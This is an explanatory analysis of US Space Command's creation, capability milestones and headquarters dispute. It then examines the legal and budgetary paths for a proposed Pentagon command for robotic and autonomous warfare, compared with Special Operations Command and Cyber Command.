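The House tried in 2017 to put a space command under Strategic Command, but negotiators removed the provision from that year's NDAA at the last moment. A subcommittee led by Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who now chairs the full Armed Services Committee, revived it in 2018, as SpaceNews reported. It stayed in the final NDAA for fiscal 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018 and required the president to establish US Space Command as a sub-unified command.

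This command would have been unusually strong for a subordinate command. The U.S. Code's *Subordinate unified command of the United States Strategic Command* (2018) called for a four-star commander, the same rank as the head of Strategic Command. All the military's space warfighting forces would be assigned to the command unless the defense secretary decided otherwise.

The commander would also have answered to the head of Strategic Command on operations, such as moving a satellite away from a threat, and to the deputy defense secretary on budgets, training and requirements, such as more money for satellite crews. The commander's powers over budgets, training and requirements resembled those of a military service. Much of the wording follows the law on Special Operations Command, including a reference to "space operations-peculiar equipment" and an inspector general to audit contracts.

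### Trump's memorandum goes further

On 18 December 2018 President Trump ordered a full combatant command instead. His one-page memorandum, *Establishment of United States Space Command as a Unified Combatant Command* (White House, 2018), gave the new command the general responsibilities of any combatant command and the space duties of Strategic Command. It also made the command the military's "joint force provider" and "joint force trainer" for space. This roughly means that the command recommends which space units should support other commanders and prepares units from different services to work together.

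In the memorandum, Trump raised the command's status but did not repeat the service-like authorities that Congress had written into law four months earlier. He did not mention budgets or purchasing, and he left the complete list of authorities to the next Unified Command Plan, so the public text doesn't show exactly which ones the commander received.

The Pentagon had hoped to open the command by the end of 2018, but the new law was an obstacle. Officials maintained that Trump didn't need Congress's approval to create a combatant command, but Congress had now ordered a different arrangement. On 8 January 2019 Patrick Shanahan, the acting defense secretary, asked the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee for a "prompt repeal". He cited lessons from Cyber Command's years under Strategic Command and argued that a full command would be more focused and could direct urgent operations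 more quickly.

By late February Congress had not acted. Trump still had to nominate a commander, and officials expected a Senate hearing in April and an opening in May. The command opened on 29 August as a full command, although the law still called for a sub-unified one. Congress repealed that provision nearly four months later, on 20 December 2019, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

### What Raymond received

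Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed the documents in the White House Rose Garden as Trump watched (SpacePolicyOnline, *U.S. Space Command Reestablished After 17-Year Hiatus*). The Department of Defense (2019) announced Space Command as the eleventh combatant command and General John Raymond as its commander. The Senate had already confirmed Raymond, so the command had a permanent leader from its first day. He also led Air Force Space Command, which trained and equipped most of the military's satellite crews.

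General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said Raymond would inherit 87 units for missile warning, satellite operations, "space control and space support". According to SpaceWar's *US Space Command to start Aug 29 officials say*, nearly 700 people were to come from Strategic Command. Raymond put the headquarters' initial staff at 287. Both figures could be right if people transferred in stages, or if the larger one included staff who worked elsewhere.

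On his first full day, Raymond divided the work between two subordinate commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Creates Subordinate Groups*. One, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, supplied other commanders with services such as GPS and communications. The other protected American satellites. The Vandenberg command was responsible for more than 17,000 people, according to the 310th Space Wing's *Combined Force Space Component Command Established at Vandenberg AFB*. Most of them presumably kept much the same jobs under a new chain of command.

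A headquarters of a few hundred people could take over a worldwide operation partly because satellite operators already had their equipment, training and procedures. Raymond told Congress in June 2019 that his first priority was a seamless transfer of control, because troops used the satellites every day. Hyten expected Strategic Command to keep helping with space duties for a while after the new command opened.

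Space Command now has a component from each of the five services. The Army's component, the Space and Missile Defense Command in Huntsville, Alabama, already existed when Space Command was created in August 2019. The Space Force's component came later because the Space Force did not exist yet.

### How a functional command became geographic

In his memorandum, Trump called Space Command a "functional" command, but the Pentagon now treats it as a geographic one. Its area begins 100 kilometers up, at a commonly used boundary of space called the Kármán line, and extends beyond the moon. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this area as "astrographic" because it contains no land and surrounds every other command's area.

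Trump had left the details of Space Command to the next Unified Command Plan, so the change almost certainly came through that document. The plan is classified, and the full reasoning isn't public. One likely reason is that Pentagon leaders had come to see space as a place where they might have to fight, like the air or the sea, rather than mainly as a source of services for troops on the ground.

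If a Russian satellite moved dangerously close to an American missile-warning satellite, a command with a purely supporting role would focus on making sure other commanders still received missile warnings. A commander with an area of responsibility would also have to plan the satellite's defense and direct the response, and might need help from other commands.

Even with the boundary, the two commanders have to work together on some threats, such as a jammer on the ground in Asia, which lies in Pacific Command's area.

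### Space Command and the Space Force

The Space Force is a service, which prepares forces, and Space Command is a combatant command, which uses them. Trump's *Space Policy Directive-4* set out this usual division in February 2019, before either organization existed.

Congress created the Space Force on 20 December 2019, in the same NDAA that repealed the provision for a sub-unified command. Its supporters wanted a service that could respond to growing threats in space and simplify purchasing decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Trump accepted 12 weeks of paid family leave for federal workers in exchange for Democratic votes, SpaceNews reported.

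The Air Force provided most of the new service by renaming Air Force Space Command. As many as 16,000 military and civilian personnel were to transfer to it, and Congress authorized no additional hiring. The service has stayed small, with about 15,400 people in fiscal 2025, according to *Space Force* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

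The Space Force buys the satellites through Space Systems Command in Los Angeles, which is a different organization from Space Command despite the similar name. The main exception is spy satellites, which are bought by the National Reconnaissance Office, an intelligence agency. Congress gave the Space Force $26.1 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Space Command can ask for a better sensor on a missile-warning satellite, for example, but the Space Force writes the budget request and manages the purchase.

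Congress's 2018 design would have given some of this influence to the space commander, who would have submitted budget proposals and set equipment priorities. Once a separate service existed to represent space programs in budget disputes, there was much less need for a combatant commander to do so.

Raymond led both the Space Force and Space Command for the Space Force's first eight months, so he could settle disagreements between the Space Force, which bought satellites, and Space Command, which used them. This arrangement ended on 20 August 2020, when General James Dickinson took over Space Command, according to U.S. Space Command's *USSPACECOM makes history with first change of command* (2020). Dickinson, an Army officer, had previously led the Army's space command in Huntsville.

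### Two years to initial capability, four to full

Dickinson declared initial operational capability (IOC) on 24 August 2021, almost two years after the activation, according to the command's magazine, *Never a Day*. The command reached full operational capability in December 2023, more than four years after the activation. That was nearly two years earlier than first projected, according to GAO's *U.S. Space Command* (2025).

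| Milestone | Expected | Actual or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | End of 2018, then May 2019 | 29 August 2019 |
| Initial operational capability (IOC) | No confirmed target | 24 August 2021 |
| Full operational capability | About late 2025, then August 2023 | December 2023 |
| Permanent headquarters in Alabama | 2031 | Late 2031 or 2032 |

The conflict with Congress's provision and the wait for a confirmed commander caused the clearest delay, pushing the opening back by eight months. Full capability was late only compared with the commander's forecast in April 2023, when he told the Air Force he expected to reach it that August.

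The April forecast surprised Air Force officials because they had thought full capability would require a permanent headquarters building. The command reached full capability in four buildings around Colorado Springs, two of them leased. GAO's auditors saw whole floors where at least two people shared each cubicle in shifts. A secure trailer left over from an earlier deployment stood outside the main building. The command also shared an Air Force computer network, so it couldn't always control when the network went down for maintenance.

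In October 2024, ten months after Space Command was declared fully capable, it had filled 1,024 of its 1,379 authorized positions, or about 74 percent. Among civilian positions, it had filled 576 of 809, or about 71 percent. Officials blamed slow federal civilian hiring and uncertainty about where the headquarters would be. Specialists with houses and children in school had good reason to hesitate over a job that might move 1,000 miles.

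About 380 contractors supported the command after the declaration, some covering for missing civilian employees. Using contractors raised costs, and they can't legally or practically do all the sensitive work that government employees do. They also tend to take their experience with them when a contract ends.

The declaration could still have been accurate. The Pentagon's test was whether the command had the right capabilities to carry out its mission, and a command can meet that test in a crowded headquarters. But officials told GAO that they could not keep working this way in the long term. The declaration also strengthened the case for staying in Colorado, since a command that was fully working there had more to lose from a move.

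### Choosing a headquarters

Space Command began in Colorado Springs, close to Northern Command and much of the military's existing space operation. The main rival for the headquarters was Redstone Arsenal, an Army base in Huntsville and a center for missile work. The Air Force was in charge of choosing the site because the Pentagon had assigned it to support the new command.

The Air Force named six candidates in May 2019, but Esper had it start again in March 2020 with a more open competition. It wrote to all 50 governors and received 66 nominations. It then scored 50 of the communities out of 100 points:

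- 40 points for how well the site suited the mission
- 30 for capacity, such as space for offices and parking
- 15 for the community
- 15 for the cost to the Pentagon.

The six finalists included Redstone and Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. Senior officials met at the White House on 11 January 2021, nine days before Trump's first term ended. The Air Force then announced Redstone as its preferred site.

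In 2022, GAO criticized how the Air Force had chosen the headquarters city. The Air Force had fully or substantially followed seven of the 21 good practices GAO assessed, partly followed seven, and followed the other seven minimally or not at all. GAO did not say that the Air Force had chosen the wrong city. The Pentagon's inspector general also recommended improvements, and Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary under President Biden, ordered a new review.

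That review lasted until June 2023 and favored Huntsville again. It found that Huntsville was cheaper, but that Colorado offered the lowest risk to operations and the fastest route to full capability. Dickinson thought the risk of moving was significant, even though he had previously worked in Huntsville. Air Force officials thought they could manage that risk by hiring extra people in advance and paying employees to stay.

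Officials expected Kendall to decide in November 2022, then in March 2023, then in June, but he never announced a decision. On 31 July 2023 the Pentagon announced that Biden had chosen Colorado to keep the command as ready as possible during a critical period. GAO later asked the White House to explain the decision, but it did not.

### How much Huntsville would save

A contractor working for the Air Force estimated that the Pentagon would save $426 million by moving Space Command to Huntsville, the best-known number in the dispute. GAO describes this as a saving over 15 years, or about $28 million a year. Defense One (2025), reporting on a later review by the Pentagon's inspector general, describes the same amount as a difference in "one-time cost" from cheaper construction and personnel. These claims differ because a one-time saving would arrive mostly during the move, while a 15-year saving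 could depend on salaries long afterward.

The estimate is also fairly weak. The Air Force itself had a "low level of confidence" in it, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Had ‘Low Level of Confidence’ in $426 Million*. GAO found that the Air Force had left out the costs of its plans to reduce disruption, such as hiring extra people. Space Command's estimates for some of these costs, particularly information technology, were much higher.

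The contractor tested whether changes in housing allowances, salaries and local building costs would alter the result. But the government sets those figures every year, and GAO thought changes in the size of the building or its staff were more likely to matter. The Air Force kept planning offices and parking for 1,450 people, although the command expected to need room for 1,800. A bigger building would cost more in either city, so this mistake doesn't necessarily favor Colorado.

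Huntsville was probably cheaper on the Air Force's assumptions, and the Air Force reached that result more than once. But nobody properly compared the saving with the disruption to the command's work. The Air Force added disruption to its analysis late and never weighted it alongside the original 21 criteria.

Keeping the headquarters in Colorado, as Biden chose to do, would have been expensive too. In July 2023 Space Command proposed a new building there for about $1.5 billion, with construction from January 2029 to January 2034. Restrictions in the NDAA for fiscal 2024 stopped the planning. They had lapsed by the end of 2024, but planning had not resumed by March 2025.

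### The 2025 decision and the move to Alabama

On 2 September 2025, in his second term, Trump announced that the headquarters would move to Huntsville after all. Olay reports in *Trump Announces Relocation of U.S. Space Command* that Trump said the move would bring Alabama more than 30,000 jobs. That figure is hard to reconcile with the command's roughly 1,700 personnel, or with the Air Force's earlier finding that the command would have minimal economic effect on any of the candidate cities.

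Trump also said that Colorado's mail-in voting was a "big factor" in the decision. Colorado sued on 29 October. The Colorado Attorney General (2025) argued that Trump was unconstitutionally punishing the state for how it runs elections, and that the administration had skipped the public notices and reports to Congress that the law requires before such a move.

In June 2026 the administration asked a federal judge to dismiss the challenge, arguing that Colorado has no veto over the move (Konieczny, 2026, *Trump Says Colo. Can't Stop US Space Command HQ Move*). A week later, the State of Alabama's *Brief of Alabama as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the administration and suggested that Biden's 2023 decision had been the real act of political retribution. Each state thus links the decision it lost to a president's wish to punish it. The ruling was still pending in July (Law360, 2026, *4 Colorado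 Cases To Watch For The Rest Of 2026*).

The Pentagon has begun moving the command while the case continues. In March it planned to move about 1,400 of the command's 1,700 positions and was offering relocation bonuses spread over several years, according to Air Force Times' *US Space Command provides update on phased headquarters relocation to Alabama* (2026). By September, 140 people were working at Redstone, about a tenth of the command by the Pentagon's count. By 11 November there were more than 200, which met the year-end goal six weeks early, according to Musick's *Space Command hits Redstone staffing goal 6 weeks early with 200-plus personnel* (2026). Some had moved from Colorado, and others were local hires.

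The command expects to have 900 people at Redstone by 2028 and to break ground on the permanent building in 2027. The building would hold about 1,800 people, but Congress has not given final approval to the funding. In April 2026 House appropriators backed $115 million for design and $450 million for construction, a total of $565 million, according to Rep. Dale Strong's *House Appropriations Committee Advances Space Command Headquarters* (2026). The House also included the $450 million in its NDAA, which it passed in July by 216 to 212, according to Axios' *NDAA's Redstone construction impact* (2026). General Stephen Whiting, the current commander, says he needs both an authorization and a full-year appropriation to stay on schedule. A continuing resolution would be a problem because it normally doesn't pay for new construction.

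The total will be much higher. Strong, who represents Huntsville, expects the building to cost "more than $2 billion", according to 256 Today's *Trump budget request advances Space Command’s permanent home at Redstone*. That is at least $500 million more than the 2023 estimate for the Colorado building, which exceeds the $426 million saving. The comparison is rough because the estimates date from different years and may not cover the same equipment. But the Pentagon would need to update the whole calculation before anyone could confidently say the move still saves money.

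Whiting led the Vandenberg command when Space Command opened in 2019. He plans to retire in early 2027, before construction begins on Space Command's first permanent headquarters. If construction goes to plan, Space Command will move in at least 12 years after its activation.

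## What the president can do alone and what needs Congress

President Trump can create Autowarcom the way he created Space Command, by signing a memorandum. The power comes from 10 U.S.C. 161, which Congress passed as part of the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Under this section the president establishes combatant commands "to perform military missions" and sets their force structure. He acts through the defense secretary, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

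Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant Commands*, the president must notify and brief Congress within 60 days after establishing a command. If Trump established Autowarcom on 1 October 2027, he would have until 30 November. Only the notice was required until December 2022, when lawmakers added the briefing but not a vote. The president can skip both steps during hostilities or an imminent threat of them.

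Section 161 sets few other conditions. As a unified combatant command, Autowarcom would need "broad, continuing missions" and forces from at least two of the three military departments. The military will need drones for a long time, so the mission should qualify. The Army has already named its component, so adding one from any other service would meet the second requirement.

Hegseth can't establish the command himself. Neither his Quantico speech nor the November memo did so, and Trump still has to sign an order.

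### Whether a new command needs a new law

Trump can set up a new unified combatant command under section 161 without Congress passing another statute. Vincent reported in December that doing so "requires statutory authorization", which is true only in the sense that section 161 is itself a statute.

A combatant command can operate without its own section in the U.S. Code chapter on combatant commands. Nine of the eleven do, including Central Command and Space Command. Only Special Operations Command and Cyber Command have separate sections.

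Presidents can also close commands this way. In January 2011, President Obama approved the closure of Joint Forces Command, which trained troops from different services together and ran experiments for them. His memorandum was two paragraphs long, excluding publication instructions, and cited section 161 and his authority as commander in chief.

But Hegseth wants more than a headquarters, and some of the rest does need Congress:

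| Step | What Trump or Hegseth can do alone | What needs Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Create the headquarters | Trump establishes it under section 161 | No vote; only the notice and briefing afterward |
| Give it units | Hegseth directs the services to assign them | No vote, if the services stay within their authorized size |
| Give it service-like authorities | Hegseth delegates powers he already holds | Powers that belong to the commander by law |
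| Appoint a four-star commander | Trump nominates an officer | Senate confirmation |
| Pay for it | Hegseth uses money that Congress has provided for such work | New appropriations, and committee consent for large transfers |

Under 10 U.S.C. 164, a combatant commander must be an officer who has completed a joint assignment as a general or admiral, unless the president waives the rule in the national interest. Section 161 doesn't require the president to wait for the Senate to confirm a commander, so Trump could probably open the headquarters under a temporary head.

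Money limits the president most. All but about $1 billion of DAWG's request depended on the reconciliation bill, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). House appropriators supported that $1 billion in June. Trump could therefore establish the command on schedule but have little money for it.

### What the Senate committee proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own version of the command in section 917 of its NDAA for fiscal 2027. It called the new headquarters the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, or RASCOM.

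The provision permits the command but does not require it. According to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the president "may establish" RASCOM under section 161. The drafters almost certainly chose "may" on purpose, because the six sections just before it say that the president "shall establish" the geographic commands. (The bill covers all six of them, so the Congressional Research Service's count of five was probably a slip.)

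Some press reports made the provision sound stronger than it is. A Breaking Defense headline said the bill "creates" the command, but the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes the bill as "permitting the establishment" of one. Tim Kaine, a Democratic member of the committee, told reporters that the amendment was "permissive, not mandatory". He supported the amendment but voted against the bill.

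The confusion may come from the rest of section 917, which lists duties that apply only if the president establishes the command. For example, the services "shall" set up components, and the commander "shall" be in charge of operational testing.

The president can already establish a command, so permission from Congress to do so adds little by itself. The duties and powers attached to that permission matter more.

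### What RASCOM would do

RASCOM's commander would handle whatever work on robotic and autonomous systems the defense secretary assigned. The bill's examples include force generation, joint training, doctrine and making different services' equipment work together. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each set up a component with its own career paths and promotion tracks. The bill does not require this of the Space Force. It excludes space systems from the command's responsibilities, along with autonomous cyber weapons, nuclear command systems, missile-defense sensors and attack-warning systems.

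The definition of robotic and autonomous systems has no weight limit, so RASCOM could work on the Reaper, which is too heavy for the drone manager's portfolio.

The committee also made fairly clear whether the command would direct drones in battle or prepare them for others, which Hegseth has left open. RASCOM could not command forces in another combatant command's area unless that area's commander handed over control or the defense secretary ordered it. The geographic commands together cover the whole Earth, so RASCOM would normally direct no battles. Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, explained in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare* (2026) that RASCOM was not meant to be "a standalone fighting force" and would mainly support the geographic commands.

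RASCOM would work partly through smaller headquarters. Its commander would set up a sub-unified command for each geographic command. RASCOM would pay for these headquarters, and the geographic commands would direct them. If Central Command wanted to combine aerial drones with unmanned boats in the Persian Gulf, a resident team of specialists would plan the operation under Central Command's orders. Southern Command's existing Autonomous Warfare Command could presumably become one of these teams. Another joint headquarters would write requirements, set standards and develop tactics. That makes at least seven subordinate headquarters, which is a lot to staff while Hegseth is cutting generals' posts.

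The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026) reports that the group, which lobbies for the Air Force and Space Force, asked the committee's leaders on 30 June to remove section 917. It objected partly to the command's role in "operational employment through other combatant commands". The limit on directing forces partly addresses this objection, since the regional commander would still decide how to fight. It doesn't address the association's other objection, that separating work on unmanned aircraft from work on crewed ones would slow both down.

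### Testing, buying and the budget

RASCOM's commander would become the main authority for operational testing of robotic and autonomous systems. Operational tests show whether a weapon works in realistic conditions and whether ordinary troops can use and maintain it. The commander could set up test ranges, write test plans and report the results. The Pentagon's independent testing office would keep its role for programs on its oversight list, but RASCOM's judgment could be decisive for most small drones.

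The purchasing powers are narrower. The bill would let the defense secretary delegate contracting authority to the commander for two kinds of purchase:

- **New equipment in limited quantities**, for experiments, tests, prototypes and the first deliveries to troops. No contract of this kind could exceed $20 million.
- **Equipment that a military department has already put in a catalog or online marketplace** at agreed prices. The $20 million limit does not apply.

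A $20 million contract would buy 1,000 attack drones at $20,000 each, which is plenty for a trial batch but far too few to supply an army. To buy a new model in large numbers, RASCOM would first need at least one department to add it to a catalog. The services would therefore keep some influence over what the command bought, but no single service would have a veto, since the Navy could list a drone that the Army had refused to list.

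The Pentagon would also have to give RASCOM a separate heading, called a major force program, in its five-year spending plan and its annual budget documents. The heading would cover training, equipment and upkeep. It would let lawmakers see what the command cost, but it would provide no money. Special Operations Command already has one, but most combatant commands don't.

### Handing force generation back to the services

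Committee staff described the command as partly temporary. One told reporters that it would move force generation for unmanned systems to the services "sometime in the future". Under this plan, RASCOM might begin by training drone crews for all the services because they are moving too slowly. Later the Army would train its own drone crews, as it already does its artillery crews, and the command would handle only standards and joint exercises.

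Section 917 of the bill makes force generation one of the command's functions and sets no date, condition or procedure for handing it over, though a handover would be a sensible way to limit the overlap with the services. The separate budget heading may make a handover harder, because an organization with its own money and training programs has good reasons to keep them. The closest thing to a check is a yearly report to Congress for about five years, which would have to describe force generation across the services.

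The committee did push the services to prepare. Section 921 would give the Navy and the Air Force 180 days to plan how each will put most of its smaller unmanned systems under one official. If those officials do well, Congress may find it easier to reduce the command's role later.

### The House and the final bill

The House passed its own NDAA in July, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It seems to have no counterpart to the command in the Senate bill. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* compares the two bills and mentions the command only in the Senate's, while for the House bill it lists required updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. The omission doesn't mean that the House opposes the command, since Hegseth announced Autowarcom two months after the House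 vote.

The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 and sent it to the full Senate. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a Senate vote or a final text. On 6 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was still addressed to the leaders of both armed services committees. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee was still citing the Senate bill by its number.

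Section 917 gives Autowarcom no powers yet. Negotiators from the two chambers normally merge their bills, and they can drop a provision that appears in only one bill, as they did with the space command provision in 2017. They could also change "may" to "shall", or rewrite the section to fit Hegseth's plan.

Section 917 gives its powers to a command "to be known as" the United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. If Trump established one called the Autonomous Warfare Command, lawyers could argue over whether it was the command Congress meant. Lawmakers could fix this by changing a few words, and West and Strasiser have a good reason to ask them to.

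The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then die. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so it will probably pass the one for fiscal 2027 too. But if the final act leaves out the command, the next regular chance is the NDAA for fiscal 2028. Congress often finishes these acts in December, and December 2027 would be two months after Autowarcom's target date.

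### What Hegseth could delegate

If Congress does not legislate, West and Strasiser's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate "available authorities". Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has.

He has quite a lot to pass on. Under 10 U.S.C. 113, the secretary can carry out most of his functions through whichever people or organizations in the department he chooses. Under 10 U.S.C. 162, the service secretaries assign units to combatant commands as he directs. And 10 U.S.C. 165 allows him to give a combatant command some of the work of supporting its forces, which otherwise falls to the services. Without any new law, he could probably:

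- assign drone units to Autowarcom and order every service to set up a component
- give its commander the drone manager's powers over requirements, technical standards and production decisions
- let it run tests of small drones that are not on the independent testing office's list
- let it sign contracts, or have a service's contracting office sign them on its behalf.

Authority to sign contracts is the least certain item. Transportation Command has no section of its own in the law, yet it signs large contracts for moving people and goods, so a combatant command can do some buying with delegated authority. But when Congress wanted the command for joint experiments to buy equipment, it passed a law in 2003 that provided for delegating limited acquisition authority to its commander. Lawmakers evidently thought a statute was necessary, or at least safer. The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command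 for cyber operations* (2022) records that Congress repealed this law in 2018. The question also matters to companies, because a contract may not bind the government if the person who signed it had no authority to do so.

Suppose Autowarcom's commander wants to buy 5,000 attack drones of a new type for a total of $100 million. The Senate's bill limits a single contract to $20 million, so the commander would have to wait until a department listed the drone in a catalog. If Hegseth relied on delegation instead, he could set a higher limit or none, so in this respect he might have more freedom without the bill.

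Delegation works best when Congress has already funded what the command wants to do. If Congress gave the $100 million to DAWG for attack drones, Hegseth could probably let Autowarcom direct the purchase at once. Whatever powers he had delegated, he would still need congressional committees' consent to move the money if Congress had given it to the Army for trucks.

Hegseth also can't hand over the services' work wholesale. Congress has made the service secretaries responsible for recruiting, training and equipping their forces, and 10 U.S.C. 125 generally bars the defense secretary from substantially transferring functions that the law assigns to particular officials. He can order the Army to train drone pilots to Autowarcom's standards, but if he tried to move all of the Army's drone training to Autowarcom, the Army's supporters in Congress would have a strong legal objection. The president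 can override this limit only while hostilities last.

A later defense secretary could also cancel delegated powers with a memo as short as the one West and Strasiser wrote in November, while powers written into law would last until Congress changed them. But because section 917 uses the word "may", a future president could probably close the command itself, as Obama closed Joint Forces Command, even if the Senate's provision became law.

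## Why a combatant command, and whether the Space Command precedent fits

Trump can legally create Autowarcom, but that doesn't explain why autonomy needs a combatant command when an office, a task force or a service might be enough. The obvious comparison is Space Command, the most recent combatant command a president added.

| | Autowarcom (planned) | Space Command |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Functional | Functional in Trump's 2018 order, now geographic |
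| Source of missions and staff | Mostly drone programs; core staff probably from Project Agincourt, the drone manager's office and DAWG | Space missions already running under Strategic Command, with 87 units and several hundred staff |
| Purchasing power | Wants service-like authorities | No comparable power made public; the Space Force buys most satellites |
| Matching service | None | Space Force, about four months younger than the command |
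| Role of Congress | Senate bill would permit a similar command | Ordered a sub-unified command in 2018, then repealed that order in 2019 |
| Time to initial operational capability (IOC) | Target of 12 months from the announcement | 32 months from Trump's order, almost 24 from activation |

Space Command needed 32 months to be ready, even though it took over work that was already under way. Autowarcom has far less existing work to take over and is supposed to be ready in 12 months.

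Reporters drew the comparison with Space Command mostly to note when the military last gained a command. The comparison appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* in June, and in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026) the day after the Quantico speech.

The plan's supporters in government have pointed to models other than Space Command. Wicker hopes for "similar success stories" to those of Special Operations Command, which Congress created in 1986. His committee's staff cited the drone forces of Ukraine and Russia, and Hegseth reportedly drew comparisons at Quantico with the war in Ukraine and the longbow. In *The lesson of 1986 for the Pentagon’s new autonomous warfare command* (2026), Arnold Punaro, a retired Marine general who once ran the committee's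 staff, asked how the Pentagon should organize once a capability "becomes central to how America fights". Special Operations Command is a more flattering comparison than Space Command, since it has purchasing powers and Space Command is best known outside the military for the dispute over its headquarters.

### A place and a kind of equipment

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and passes over several commanders' regions, so none of them could sensibly take charge of it. Someone still has to decide whether to move it away from a threat. Before 2019 that person was the head of Strategic Command, whose first priority was nuclear weapons. Space Command took over a set of daily operations and put them under a commander who had no higher priority.

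Autonomy has no equivalent set of operations. "It's not a new domain," a Senate committee staff member told Defense One in June, because unmanned systems already work in the air, on the water and beneath it. An unmanned submarine that hunts for mines in the Strait of Hormuz works beside crewed ships in Central Command's area of responsibility, and the same admiral commands both. Its mission would be the same if the Navy sent a crewed minesweeper instead.

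Closing Space Command would leave thousands of satellite operators in need of a new commander, but every American drone will still have a commander even if Autowarcom never opens. A drone may lack a radio that works with the radios around it, a trained pilot or a replacement next month, but these are problems of preparation and supply, which the 1986 arrangement assigns to the services.

The difference will probably grow as the equipment spreads. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, expects many robots to become part of a soldier's personal gear, according to *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* in Responsible Statecraft, which the institute publishes. Radios also became personal gear in the last century, and the military ended up with radio specialists and common standards but no Radio Command. But the Joint Tactical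 Radio System failed partly because nobody was in charge of making the services agree.

The software that links drones is a harder case. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, argue that it matters more than the drones themselves. It combines reports from many sensors, keeps aircraft from colliding and assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of machines at once. They want one system for all the services, so that an Army scout drone can find a target for a Navy attack drone that happens to be closer. Somebody would have to run that network across the services every day, which is more like running a satellite fleet than buying quadcopters is. But Autowarcom's approved mission is about building and sustaining unmanned systems, and doesn't mention running a network.

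### Special Operations Command or Cyber Command

Wicker's model, Special Operations Command, is better than the reporters'. It also works on land, at sea and in the air, prepares units that other commanders usually direct, and buys some of its own equipment. Before Autowarcom, an essay in War on the Rocks, a defense website, proposed using that model for a combatant command to speed up the use of new technologies, staffed by specialists in getting inventors and operators to work together. The essay argued against adding another lab because, by its count, the Defense Department already had 76 research labs and agencies.

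Wicker illustrated his case with a rescue in June 2026. Two crew members of an Army Apache helicopter had ended up in the Strait of Hormuz. Within two hours, Task Force 59, a Navy unit that specializes in unmanned systems, sent a 24-foot unmanned boat, which found the men and picked them up. Wicker wants a command so that the military stops treating units like this as temporary assignments.

The rescue also counts against his argument, because a Navy task force under Central Command carried it out without a new four-star headquarters. His point about careers is stronger. Drone specialists are now in a similar position to special operations officers before 1986, who often had poor chances of promotion if they stayed in that field. Special Operations Command gave those officers a senior officer with an interest in their careers.

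But Special Operations Command has tens of thousands of people assigned to it and a natural limit on what it buys, while Autowarcom so far has neither.

Cyber Command shares Autowarcom's problem of fast-changing technology, and it too relies on the services for people. However, it attacks and defends networks itself from its headquarters in Maryland, which makes it more like Space Command than like a supplier of drones. Its reliance on the services is a warning for Autowarcom. They recruit and train the cyber teams, and lawmakers have complained for years that too few of the people they send are properly trained. Four-star rank did not fix that, and Congress later had to give the commander more control over the budget.

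Special Operations Command is therefore the closer model for what Autowarcom would do, while Cyber Command is the closer model for how long it might take. Cyber Command gained its rank and purchasing powers gradually, but Hegseth wants Autowarcom to skip the early stages.

### What a command might fix

The Washington Times (2026) reported in June on the complaint that drone programs are too scattered across the Pentagon, and evidence for it is easy to find. In March 2026 Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a formal program and, in effect, the core of the Pentagon's effort to connect all its forces. But according to CSIS, the Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Army each continued their own integration project. Drone makers also ship their own control software, so an infantry company with drones from two makers may need two systems to fly them.

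Hegseth has already given the drone manager power over standards and budgets, so a command may not need to have it too. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* pointed out in the summer that the Pentagon could plausibly point to the manager if it preferred not to create the Senate's command. One argument for a command is that the manager's portfolio excludes several important drones, including the Navy's MQ-25 tanker and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. But Hegseth could add programs to the portfolio with another memo.

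A purchasing office is less able to fix the shortage of trained units. If 500 attack drones arrive at a base in the Pacific, they are useless until someone has trained the crews, found storage for the batteries, written instructions for flying near crewed aircraft and arranged repairs. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* reports that committee staff thought this had been the real weakness of Replicator. One of them said the program bought equipment but still left the problem of forming units around it and getting those units to the commanders.

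Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the think tank Defense Priorities, objected over the summer that a new headquarters would duplicate existing work, including at senior levels. The Army has since strengthened her case. Its renamed autonomy headquarters is supposed to develop ideas for using drones throughout the Army, and *Army’s new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army also intends to speed up purchasing. The drone manager's office, the Army and Autowarcom could soon all be trying to simplify the same purchases.

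The committee answers the charge of duplication by arguing that the overlap would be temporary, since the services would eventually take over the training. This argument makes the most sense when one service is ahead and the others are slow to follow. If the Marine Corps has worked out how to train drone crews in six weeks, a central headquarters can make the Army use the same course.

*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) gives fast-changing technology as the reason for the command, which is meant to repair an acquisition system that can't keep up. Autowarcom would receive reports from every region. If a new jammer appeared in the Middle East in March, the command could send the solution to crews in the Pacific before the same jammer appeared there in April.

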